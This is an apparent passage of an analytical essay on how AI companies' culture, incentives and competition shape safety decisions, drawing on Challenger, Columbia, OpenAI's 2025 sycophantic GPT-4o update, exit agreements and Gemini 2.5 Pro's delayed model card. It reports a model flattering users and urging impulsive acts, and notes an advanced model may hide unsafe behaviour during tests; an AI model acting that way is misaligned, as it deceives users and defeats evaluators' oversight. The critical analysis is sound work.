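Further evidence can help decide between the two explanations. Real expertise should show in a company's record, so a lab that has often dismissed outside warnings and usually been right has earned some confidence. A company that says its model is too weak to need a report should be willing to say how strong a model must be to need one, and to accept the same threshold for its rivals. A company that calls a failure a fluke should be able to say, preferably before another failure occurs, what evidence would change its mind.

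Even innocent secrecy can produce arrogance. Kidd takes an example from research on the British government under Tony Blair, where a real need for confidentiality combined with a siege mentality and habitual caution. Together they made it hard for diverse opinions, or the consequences of the government's own actions, to reach it. An AI company has good reasons to keep its methods from competitors and its most dangerous findings from everyone. But people who can discuss their work only with colleagues rarely hear from anyone who thinks the whole approach is mistaken, and they may come to believe that no sensible person thinks so.

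Arrogance is also hard to detect from within, because arrogant people are usually the last to notice it. Leaders may present it as a strength. Kidd recalls that Blair answered the charge of arrogance by claiming to have "a sense of direction". A company's claim to have a humble culture is therefore weak evidence that it has one.

### Believing a warning and doing nothing

A company can listen to a warning, believe it and still carry on as before. Fricker calls this inferential inertia. UMBC's *When Being Believed Is Not Enough* (2020), the announcement of a lecture she was due to give, defines it as what happens "when people fail to think through the implications of new information owing to prejudice". She argues that institutions can have this vice as well as individuals. For example, a company might believe a junior employee who reports harassment and file her complaint, but leave the harasser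 in charge of her team.

The term can also usefully cover any institution's failure to draw and act on the conclusions its own information supports, whether or not prejudice is the cause. *Multi-professional healthcare teams, medical dominance, and institutional epistemic injustice*, which applies Fricker's ideas to medicine, suggests that an institution can also depart from its values by letting lapses go unpunished or by adopting processes and standards that conflict with those values. A hospital that values patients' accounts of their symptoms but allows five minutes per appointment will often fail to act on those accounts, even if no doctor there is prejudiced.

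In an earlier case at OpenAI, the people making the decision had the warning, so this was inferential inertia rather than the failure to share information that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed too readily. OpenAI found that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, explained what had gone wrong.

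Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good. So had its A/B tests, in which the company compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. But some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but the launch process included no test for it. OpenAI chose to trust the good results over the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

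The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and it later acknowledged that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. A/B tests have a similar weakness, because people tend to like a model that flatters them.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that one update in ten is sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of sycophantic updates but only 10 per cent of sound ones. Their unease about this update then raises the chance that it is sycophantic from 10 per cent to 40. Now suppose that 90 per cent of sycophantic updates and 80 per cent of sound ones do well in A/B tests, whatever the testers thought. A good result raises the chance slightly further, to about 43 per cent. It should not have reassured anyone, because a sycophantic model would probably have produced it too.

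This looks like inferential inertia in the broad sense. The decision-makers had the testers' reports and the test results, and the company already knew that flattery was a risk. They needed to ask whether a flattering model would have done badly in the tests, but apparently they either didn't ask or didn't act on the answer. In OpenAI's defence, a vague impression is hard to act on. If testers also felt uneasy about half of all sound updates, their unease would raise the chance of sycophancy only from 10 per cent to about 12, and a company that stopped for every such impression would hardly ever launch anything. Outsiders cannot tell how seriously OpenAI should have taken its testers without knowing how often the testers had been right before.

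Fricker's narrower definition fits the case less well, because there is no sign that anyone discounted the testers out of prejudice. Staff may have trusted numbers more than impressions, but that is a preference about evidence, not people. The case would be closer to prejudice if engineers considered colleagues who work by talking to a model less expert than those who run statistical tests.

Arrogance isn't a good description either. OpenAI favoured the reactions of ordinary users over the judgement of its own experts, and the people deciding may well have thought of this as humility. OpenAI's published rules already prohibited its models from being sycophantic, so the problem wasn't a lack of good values. Carel and Kidd argue that a good ethos needs suitable values, procedures that put them into practice and outcomes to match. OpenAI had the value but no test for sycophancy, and so no procedure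 to protect that value. In this respect it was more like Fricker's school than like the department that hides its failures.

Only similar cases would suggest a pattern. OpenAI's on-call staff also had a real but unclear warning in June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and let the test continue. But two cases fourteen months apart are weak evidence about a company that makes such decisions all the time. They are also a biased sample, because the public seldom hears about warnings that a company heeded or that it ignored without harm.

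OpenAI's candour afterwards counts somewhat in its favour, particularly against a charge of arrogance. It lost little by admitting to the flattery, since users had already noticed it. But it also disclosed that testers had been uneasy, which people outside had no way of knowing and which it could have left out. That disclosure is good evidence that people at OpenAI were willing to examine their own mistakes.

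Candour is weaker evidence against inferential inertia, because a company can describe a mistake well and then repeat it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let some volunteers try updates early, and to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the numbers looked good. The best check on the last promise would be a later launch decision in which the numbers were good but the testers were uneasy. The model that OpenAI shelved in October 2026 is not such a case, because it had failed the company's formal safety tests.

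### Who decides what evaluators look at

A company that reports its own mistakes still chooses which ones to describe and how. Some AI safety advocates complain that frontier AI companies have similar influence over outside evaluations, because they can decide what evaluators test and insist on approving what the evaluators publish. An evaluator who reports no serious problems may not have had the chance to look in the right place. These critics also object that version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, leaves important judgements to the company. A full external review depends partly on whether a model is "highly capable" and whether Anthropic has "significantly redacted" its report, and Anthropic decides both.

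Critics extend the complaint to companies' own essays and incident reports, which they think present seriously flawed safety methods as steady progress. They argue that having decent employees doesn't show that a lab can be trusted, just as a pleasant personality and little damage so far don't show that one of its models is safe.

The companies have reasonable replies. Evaluators who could look at anything and publish all of it might reveal trade secrets, or details that would help someone build a weapon. Evaluators also have limited time and may waste it without advice from the people who built the model. Giving them that advice does not obstruct the evaluation, though denying them access to parts of the model may.

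These replies justify some limits, but not hiding them. A company can usually say that it excluded a certain kind of test, and roughly why, without revealing anything dangerous. Some critics therefore want evaluators to refuse work if a company sets limits and won't let them be made public. A company that rejected this modest condition would look worse than one that kept its limits and explained them.

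Public criticism can also make companies more secretive. OpenAI and Anthropic have been more open about their safety work than most competitors, which has given critics more to object to. If openness brings only blame, a company's lawyers will sensibly advise it to publish less. Critics who recognise this problem propose giving more credit for actions that are hard to fake, such as reporting an incident before anyone else discovers it, than for essays and promises. Placing evaluators inside the companies may partly address the criticism, depending on what the evaluators are free to examine and publish.

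### Stubborn people in a humble company

Hiring humble people may not be enough to keep a company from being arrogant. In *Knowledge from vice* (2020), the philosophers Neil Levy and Mark Alfano argue that dispositions that count as epistemic vices in an individual may be virtues in common social settings. The philosopher Mandi Astola uses the term "Mandevillian virtues" for virtues that a group has partly because of its members' faults. She named them after Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century writer who argued that private vices can bring public benefits.

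Suppose three testers are looking for a dangerous flaw in a model. The most experienced has a 40 per cent chance of finding it with her method, and the other two have a 30 per cent chance each with theirs. If they modestly copy her method and add nothing to it, the team's chance stays at 40 per cent. If instead each stubbornly sticks to their own method, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three miss the flaw is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29 per cent. The team then has about a 71 per cent chance of finding it. The two junior testers are wrong to think their methods are as good as hers, but their stubbornness makes the team much more likely to find the flaw.

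This works only if the company takes a report from any one of them seriously. If the manager acts only when all three have found the flaw, the chance falls to 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 4 per cent. Their stubbornness then makes the company worse at learning about its model than if they all copied their senior colleague.

Humble staff are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a humble company. Testers who doubt their own judgement may mention that a model feels slightly off but not pursue it. Their manager may defer to the test results, and the executives to the manager. The company may then launch the model with great confidence even though everyone involved was modest.

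A company that hired stubborn testers by accident would be lucky rather than humble. But suppose a manager knows she could be wrong about the model, so she chooses testers who will not defer to her and promises to investigate whatever they find. The company then has a procedure that accounts for the company's fallibility, even if none of the testers ever admits a mistake.

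## How culture makes a vice ordinary

A company that promises to investigate every strange test result will probably do so at first. But if the first ten results prove harmless, the eleventh will seem less urgent, and someone with a deadline may sensibly decide that it can wait. In a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how such decisions can end in disaster, through a process she called normalisation of deviance. People notice something that departs from the standard, find a reason to think it is safe, and go ahead. When nothing goes wrong, they start to treat the departure as normal and judge the next one by a lower standard. Decent people can carry out a company's vice in this way without deciding to be reckless.

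### The Challenger O-rings

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets came in segments, and each joint had two rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup, to keep hot gas from escaping. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected the gas to touch the rings. A test in 1977 showed that the joints opened under pressure instead of closing. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, recommended a redesign and soon afterwards drafted a memo warning of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol did not think the problem was serious, and the shuttle began flying in 1981 without a redesign.

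| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | The first erosion of an O-ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and kept flying because a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
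| January 1985 | Heat damage to a backup ring, for the first time, after the coldest launch so far | Accepted the risk, which Thiokol called "not desirable" |
| April 1985 | A main ring that had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and a backup ring that had lost 0.032 | Imposed a formal launch constraint, which the project manager waived for every later flight |

The 1984 calculation left a margin of about 5 per cent, and a year later a ring lost nearly twice as much material as the supposed maximum. This should have made NASA doubt the calculation for every joint. But the ring came from a joint in the rocket's nozzle, and NASA concluded that the ring could never have sealed and that a low-pressure leak test had not detected this. From then on, NASA relied on a test at higher pressure, which also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure on the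 nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then to 88.

Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the engineers had reasons not to be alarmed. Some of the evidence was mixed. Damage appeared in August 1984, for example, but not on the next two flights. Other damage seemed unlikely to happen again, such as that of January 1985, which Thiokol linked to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. By the summer of 1985, damage was so common that it seemed normal for the boosters. NASA had also completed 24 safe flights, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 in a row would be safe more than a third of the time.

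Challenger's launch was forecast to be far colder than any earlier one. The night before, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. (These figures leave out the nozzle joints.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Choosing the dividing line afterwards makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was, but it was strong enough to justify waiting for a warmer day.

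NASA had warned in its own list of critical parts since December 1982 that a leak at one of these joints could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, because the backup ring might not work. Managers still believed that they nearly always had a working backup. A group that knowingly takes a risk can therefore stop noticing it over time, and then it looks merely negligent. To judge it fairly, we have to ask what people knew when they first lowered the standard. Thiokol has less of an excuse, because its engineer Roger Boisjoly warned a vice-president in July 1985 that the same failure in another joint could cost lives.

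### The same agency 17 years later

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam had come off the same part of the tank on 10 per cent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. The Board concluded that the accident was a product of the programme's history and management, "not a random event". According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the Board held that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

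NASA had tried to change after Challenger. The managers responsible for the launch moved to other jobs or retired early, and the agency created a new safety office and began recording every anomaly. But as Vaughan points out, the safety staff at NASA's centres still got their money from the programmes they were checking. Budget cuts later reduced their numbers, and each safe flight made the cuts seem reasonable. If different managers repeated the pattern, the characters of the 1986 managers cannot fully explain it. This supports the view that an organisation's structure and ethos can keep a vice going when the people change.

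The two inquiries disagreed about how much to blame individuals. The Challenger commission criticised managers for keeping problems from their superiors. Vaughan replies that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, and that senior officials failed to see the danger because they depended on the project teams to interpret the evidence. She calls this structural secrecy. Her claim that everyone knew seems too strong, since NASA's chief engineer testified that he had not known the backup O-ring was unreliable. Still, a formal review open to all the relevant specialists approved flight after flight, so secretive managers can't be the whole explanation.

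The Columbia inquiry is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff and, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes, largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. Investigators also start from disasters, so they rarely learn how often people tolerate an anomaly and nothing bad happens. NASA always stopped flying to repair faults it recognised as serious, such as a cracked fuel duct, so normalisation is mainly a danger with ambiguous faults.

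### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies face many ambiguous faults. When OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert in June 2026, they may have been responding as NASA's engineers did to a little erosion. Kroll, Smart and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that AI companies are repeating the mistakes behind several famous disasters, partly because they treat good scores on standard tests as proof of safety. A lab might decide that models below a certain score are safe to release. If nothing terrible follows the first few releases, staff will trust the threshold more, even if nobody has shown that the score measures the danger.

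The comparison is weaker in other respects. NASA's engineers could measure erosion and knew that the design allowed for none, whereas AI companies set many of their own limits and revise them as they learn. Raising a limit may be normalisation of deviance or a reasonable correction of a limit that was too strict. It helps to check whether the company had evidence for the new limit before a model exceeded the old one.

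AI models are also harder to test than O-rings. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) notes that commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody can set a meaningful figure like this for AI, because there is no long record of failures, the ways a model might fail are poorly defined, and its behaviour keeps changing. Researchers also can't test a model to the point of catastrophe. Worse, an advanced model, unlike an O-ring, may hide unsafe behaviour during a test.

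Kroll and colleagues would dispute some of this. They deny that AI is too new for traditional safety methods, and they reject the focus on hypothetical future catastrophes, which they think distracts from present harms. But the two papers are mostly about different things. Busy people probably learn to discount a warning in much the same ways whether it concerns rubber or software. If Navaie is right about the technology, AI companies should be even more wary than NASA of reassuring themselves with past success.

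### Roles, norms and corrupted habits

Normalisation changes what people believe is dangerous, but it does not explain why people help to carry out decisions at work that would alarm them if they heard about them at home. In his 1999 essay "Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency", the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines one such person, a railway official called J, who has learned to care about running trains on time and to take no interest in what they carry. During a war, some of the trains carry Jews to extermination camps. J says afterwards, truthfully, that he did not know. MacIntyre thinks J is still responsible, because he helped to make himself someone who would not ask.

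MacIntyre calls this compartmentalisation. Each part of a person's life has its own standards, and the person moves between them without judging any of them from outside. He recalls that executives at power companies gave different answers to essentially the same question depending on whether they answered as executives, parents or citizens, and did not seem to notice. Something similar may have happened at Thiokol. In December 1985 Brian Russell, who was working on a repair for the O-rings, asked to have the problem marked as closed, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

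Unlike J, many staff at AI companies talk openly about the dangers of their work. They could still compartmentalise by discussing human extinction at lunch and only the launch date in meetings. Some division of labour is unavoidable, since an engineer who asked at every meeting whether the company should be building AI would get little done. But someone in the company needs to have the job of asking that question, and the rest of the staff need a way to reach that person.

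People may also go along with a practice because they misjudge what their colleagues think. Social norms, in Bicchieri's sense, depend on what people expect of one another, and these expectations can be wrong. In a Princeton study published in 1993, students thought that other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they were themselves. A norm against delaying launches could survive in the same way if each employee wants the others to stop following it but assumes that they approve of it.

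Small differences between people can decide whether such a norm collapses. Suppose ten engineers all want a delay. The first will say so unprompted, the second will speak up once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten have asked for a delay. If the first engineer were slightly more timid and also waited for one colleague to speak, nobody would say anything, although all ten would still want a delay. The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced this kind of model in 1978. The two teams differ only in one person's nerve, though an outsider might call the first team brave and the second cowardly. An anonymous poll before the meeting would probably help the second team more than telling its members to be braver.

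More worryingly, a workplace may change what people are like. In *Epistemic Corruption and Social Oppression*, Kidd uses "epistemic corruption" for damage to a person's character as a thinker, caused by people, conditions or structures that encourage epistemic vices. An institution can give someone a new vice or bring out a dormant one. It can also make an existing vice stronger, harder to shift or broader, as when someone who was dogmatic only about music becomes dogmatic about everything. Corruption can also be passive, when people never get the chance to develop good habits. For example, a young safety tester who has never seen anyone delay a launch may never learn how to argue for a delay.

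Kidd lists several conditions that corrupt people. An institution may penalize honesty, reward bad conduct, or mock those who set a good example. It may also give vices more flattering names, calling arrogance "confidence" and dogmatism "tenacity." In an AI company, impatience with outside critics might be called "focus." Kidd developed the idea mainly to explain what oppression does to people, but he also applies it to the privileged, whom he considers especially prone to arrogance. He thinks few environments are wholly corrupting, because almost every workplace also has people worth imitating.

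Corruption can be hard to distinguish from compartmentalisation while someone still works at the company. If a careless tester becomes careful after moving to another employer, the old role probably caused the carelessness. If the carelessness persists, the old job may have corrupted the tester, or the tester may have been careless before taking it.

### What insiders have reported

Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on the control of much more capable AI with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. But he also told the remaining staff that they could bring about the cultural change OpenAI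 needed, so he probably did not think them all corrupt. Sutskever, who left the same week, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial".

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped to build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, published a warmer account in July 2025, soon after leaving. He described a company that had grown from about 1,000 people to 3,000 in a year, where staff could act on an idea without waiting for permission and a small team had built and launched Codex in seven weeks. Everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing, he wrote, and more people worked on safety than outsiders supposed, though mostly on practical problems such as abuse and self-harm. He and Leike do not contradict each other. French-Owen was mainly describing people's motives and Leike the company's priorities, and well-meaning people can work hard on the wrong priorities.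 (David Robinson's later essay combines both claims.)

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a letter to colleagues, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not say exactly why he left. His remark is too general to support a charge of recklessness, since honest people in almost any organisation could say the same. But it does suggest that sincerely held good values were not enough to determine what Anthropic did.

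People who leave and speak out are a very unrepresentative sample. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 100 of them think its culture is broken. In one year, 20 of those 100 leave and ten explain why in public. Of the other 900, 90 leave and only two write about it. Ten of the 12 public accounts will be critical, although nine in ten employees disagree with them. Many who stay do disagree with the critics, or think they can do more good from inside. For example, Evan Hubinger shares much of the alarm about AI and still works at Anthropic.

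But the people who stay are a selected group too. Some of those with the strongest objections have already left, and those who remain have colleagues and careers to protect. Leike and Sharma also held senior safety jobs, so they were better placed than most employees to see how their companies treated warnings. Their testimony is good evidence that safety staff struggled to influence decisions, but it can't show how common their view was.

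### Keeping standards from slipping

High-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, operate dangerous technology for many years with very few accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues, these organisations tend to treat small irregularities and near misses as information about the whole system, and to value maintenance as well as invention. Several people check the same thing, but everyone knows who makes the decision. After a failure, they try to improve the system before looking for someone to blame. Teams can also hold a premortem, in which they imagine that their project has already failed and list possible reasons. This makes it easier to voice a doubt that everyone secretly shares.

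Kroll and colleagues think AI companies have failed to learn six lessons from past disasters. In their view, the companies underestimate risk, reward releases more than caution, work in a permanent rush and discourage staff from reporting bad news. The companies also assume that safe components make a safe system, and they push responsibility for failures onto users and operators. One of the paper's examples is Silicon Valley Bank, where staff changed the assumptions in the risk model after an internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. The examples show that these faults can be dangerous, but not how common they are in AI companies or how many firms with the same faults have avoided disaster.

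Copying the habits of safer organisations may not be enough. Kroll and colleagues warn that a company cannot simply install a culture as it would an operating system. Experiments have found, for example, that appointing someone to play devil's advocate has little effect if colleagues regard the criticism as an exercise. This is a problem for the advice to ask people with no stake in a project to argue against it. Such critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision.

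A more promising model comes from the teams that keep large websites running. If a company promises that its service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. After that, the team stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can override the rule, but they have to explain why afterwards. Because the company sets the limit in advance, staff don't have to argue about each failure while a launch is waiting. An AI company could set a similar limit on unexplained safety alerts, and pause launches when it reaches that limit. But the method works for websites partly because the company itself loses money when they fail, and a company has less reason to keep such a rule when strangers would suffer the harm.

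Stated values can also guide conduct under some conditions. Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, interviewed 30 employees at five technology companies in Britain. Most knew their company's values well and said these affected their work. The values seemed to help when colleagues and managers visibly lived by them, when they described the company accurately, and when employees already believed in them. People then have less need to compartmentalise, because they can use the same standards at work as elsewhere. The companies shared the value of challenging the status quo, and several interviewees said they felt free to question decisions. Two interviewees were more sceptical, including a graduate recruit who called the values "corporate garb".

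These findings are encouraging but limited. The companies helped choose who took part. Maile and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given flattering answers, and the researchers did not check what employees actually did. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and none of the companies was a frontier AI company.

Strong agreement about values can also do harm. One interviewee said the culture produced "antibodies" against people with big egos, and another said that anyone who did not share the company's core beliefs might not belong there. The same reaction could drive out a tester who keeps objecting to a launch. A value such as challenging the status quo protects that tester only if colleagues apply it to the launch date as well as to ideas for new products.

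## Whether competition and pay explain the conduct better than character

A tester who objects to a launch date may face commercial pressure as well as the company's culture. If the company waits, it may lose customers to a rival, and its investors and staff may lose money. Some people think this pressure explains everything that critics call recklessness. They argue that any company under the same pressure would act the same way, so calling one of them reckless adds nothing to the explanation. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came close to this view when he said "The companies are doing what companies do" in an interview quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site for teaching ethics.

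### A delay that does not pay

Suppose delaying a launch would cut the chance of an accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, and an accident would cost 100 units. The delay would save 3 units on average and cost the company 1 unit in lost sales, so it would be worthwhile overall. But the company bears only a tenth of the cost of an accident, because most of the harm falls on strangers who can't make it pay. The delay would therefore save the company only 0.3 units on average and cost it 1, so the company launches, and people as a whole are on average 2 units worse off than if it had waited.

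The company could decide not to wait even if everyone there understood the risk. The directors may be calculating correctly, and if the shareholders replaced them, the new directors would get the same answer. Waiting would become the better choice for the company if it had to bear more than a third of the cost of accidents, or if it had no rivals and its customers simply waited, so that the delay cost only 0.2.

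### Where the pressure comes from

AI companies need a great deal of money. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both need to sell shares to the public to pay for computing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company had $131 billion on hand but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. The company must keep paying for computing even if a launch is late. Investors may also dislike caution in itself. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value its shares less because of this.

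Competition affects both when AI companies act and what safety rules they keep. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" because Google's Gemini was catching up with ChatGPT. *It's code red for ChatGPT* (Pierce, 2025) recalls that Google had to scramble three years earlier. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The newsletter Memorandum reports that the company would now pause only if it were leading the race and the risk of catastrophe were material.

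Staff have a stake in this because much of their pay is in shares. Wilson cites an estimate that early employees and investors at the two companies sold $14 billion of shares in five years. Shares make staff care about what happens to the company, but in the example nine-tenths of the harm happens to other people. *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this change for those who judge whether a model is dangerous. One reader objected that AI companies may not have the cash, which is hard to believe of Anthropic now. Ordinary comforts can matter too. Ethics Unwrapped repeats the story of a senior employee at an AI start-up who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AI would end life as we know it. When someone asked how he could help to build it, he replied that "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car".

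There is less public evidence about promotion. *AI in Incentive Plans*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how some companies reward executives for introducing AI, but these companies only use AI, so it doesn't show how AI developers treat their engineers. Still, even a fair manager would find caution hard to reward. An engineer who ships has a product to show for it, while a tester who insists on waiting usually has only a missed date. If the company in the example delayed 100 launches, about three of the delays would prevent an accident, 96 launches would have gone well anyway, one would fail despite the delay, and nobody could tell which three delays had mattered.

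### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The promise lasted for life, and even admitting it existed would break it, according to the Vox text in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* adds that some people had only a week to decide, when millions of dollars might be at stake.

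Altman apologised and said that he had not known about the threat, though Vox then published company documents containing such terms and bearing his signature. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

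Competition explains part of this. A company in a race wants to keep its secrets, and many technology companies ask staff to sign non-disclosure agreements. But a ban on criticism covers much more than secrets. The equity provision also predates the present race, which ChatGPT set off in 2022. The blogger Hasnain quotes a leaked message in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted that the provision dated from 2019. Business Insider quotes an employment lawyer who called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". If it was unusual, most companies protect their secrets without such a threat.

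It is less clear which vice the agreements reveal. If the executives signed papers without noticing what was in them, they were careless with their employees' rights. If they knew, they were using people's savings to keep criticism from the public, which is much worse. Kwon wrote that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, but OpenAI announced the change only after Vox's report. The damage may also have outlasted the clause. *Is OpenAI OK?*, a critical essay on the company's decline, argues that staff who had seen the threat could no longer feel safe speaking up, and adds that in July 2025 OpenAI still had the power to stop people from selling their shares.

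### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, although its own researchers had helped introduce model cards in 2019. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three sets of promises that the release seemed to break. For example, Google had agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish a safety report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

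Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He suspected that Google either had not finished its tests or had decided to withhold the results until every user had the model. A longer report followed in late June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed a letter in August calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust".

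Google rejected the charge. It had explained the missing card by calling the release "experimental", according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. It told Fortune that it had tested the model before releasing it, and that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promises a detailed report once per family of models, after general release. Google also told the lawmakers that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. A limited trial before a full release is reasonable, and a final report may be more useful than a hurried one. However, Google was also making this model widely available to American students, and although the "experimental" label indicated how sure Google was of the model, it did not reduce their exposure to it.

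Other companies had similar lapses at about the same time, which suggests a common cause. OpenAI published its report on a tool called Deep Research weeks late and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Critics said Meta's model card for Llama 4 had too little detail. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first was "more prevalent than it used to be". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* concludes that only regulation will make companies behave responsibly.

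But competition explains a skipped test better than it explains an unpublished result. If Google had finished its tests, as it said, it could have released a six-page summary with the model and lost little or no time to its rivals. In that case, the likelier explanation is that informing the public was a low priority. If the tests were unfinished, competition explains more, but then Google's assurances were misleading. OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models on the day Google's card came out and had published a safety report on them by the next day, so competition evidently did not prevent a company from reporting promptly.

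### What the delay example leaves out

The example assumes that the company gives no weight to harm to others, which is already a fact about its character. Changing that assumption changes the result. The table shows what three companies would do if they faced the same accident risk and differed only in how much weight they gave to harm to others.

| Cost of the delay | Ignores strangers' losses | Counts them at half its own | Counts them in full |
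|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| 1 | Launches | Waits | Waits |
| 2 | Launches | Launches | Waits |
| 4 | Launches | Launches | Launches |

When the delay costs 1, a company would wait if it counted a stranger's loss at just over a quarter of its own. So pressure and character both help explain what a company does, and the claim that any company would have launched is true only of companies that care very little about outsiders. When the delay costs 4, it costs more than it saves, so launching isn't reckless.

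Even if every company launched, they might all be reckless. Suppose that passengers tip so well for speed that every taxi driver in a city jumps the rising drawbridge. The tips explain why they do it, but each driver still knowingly takes an unjustified risk. Extreme pressure can reduce blame, however, as it does for a prisoner who talks under torture. A company that would go bankrupt if it waited would deserve less blame for launching, though it might still deserve some for entering the race. Competition may also push careful companies out of the lead. The remaining leaders would then behave alike because they were all willing to launch, and their character would explain much of their conduct.

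Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME a version of the company's familiar defence, that pausing alone would not make the world safer. In the example, this would be right if the delay led a rival to rush and raised the rival's accident risk from 4 per cent to 7, cancelling the 3 units saved. But if the rival's risk rose only to 5 per cent, the delay would still save 2 units and cost 1. Kaplan's argument therefore depends on how rivals would react, and a company has an interest in believing that they would react badly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to restore its commitment. A promise to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing expensive, so competition is a poor reason to drop it unless the company has learned something new about what a pause would achieve.

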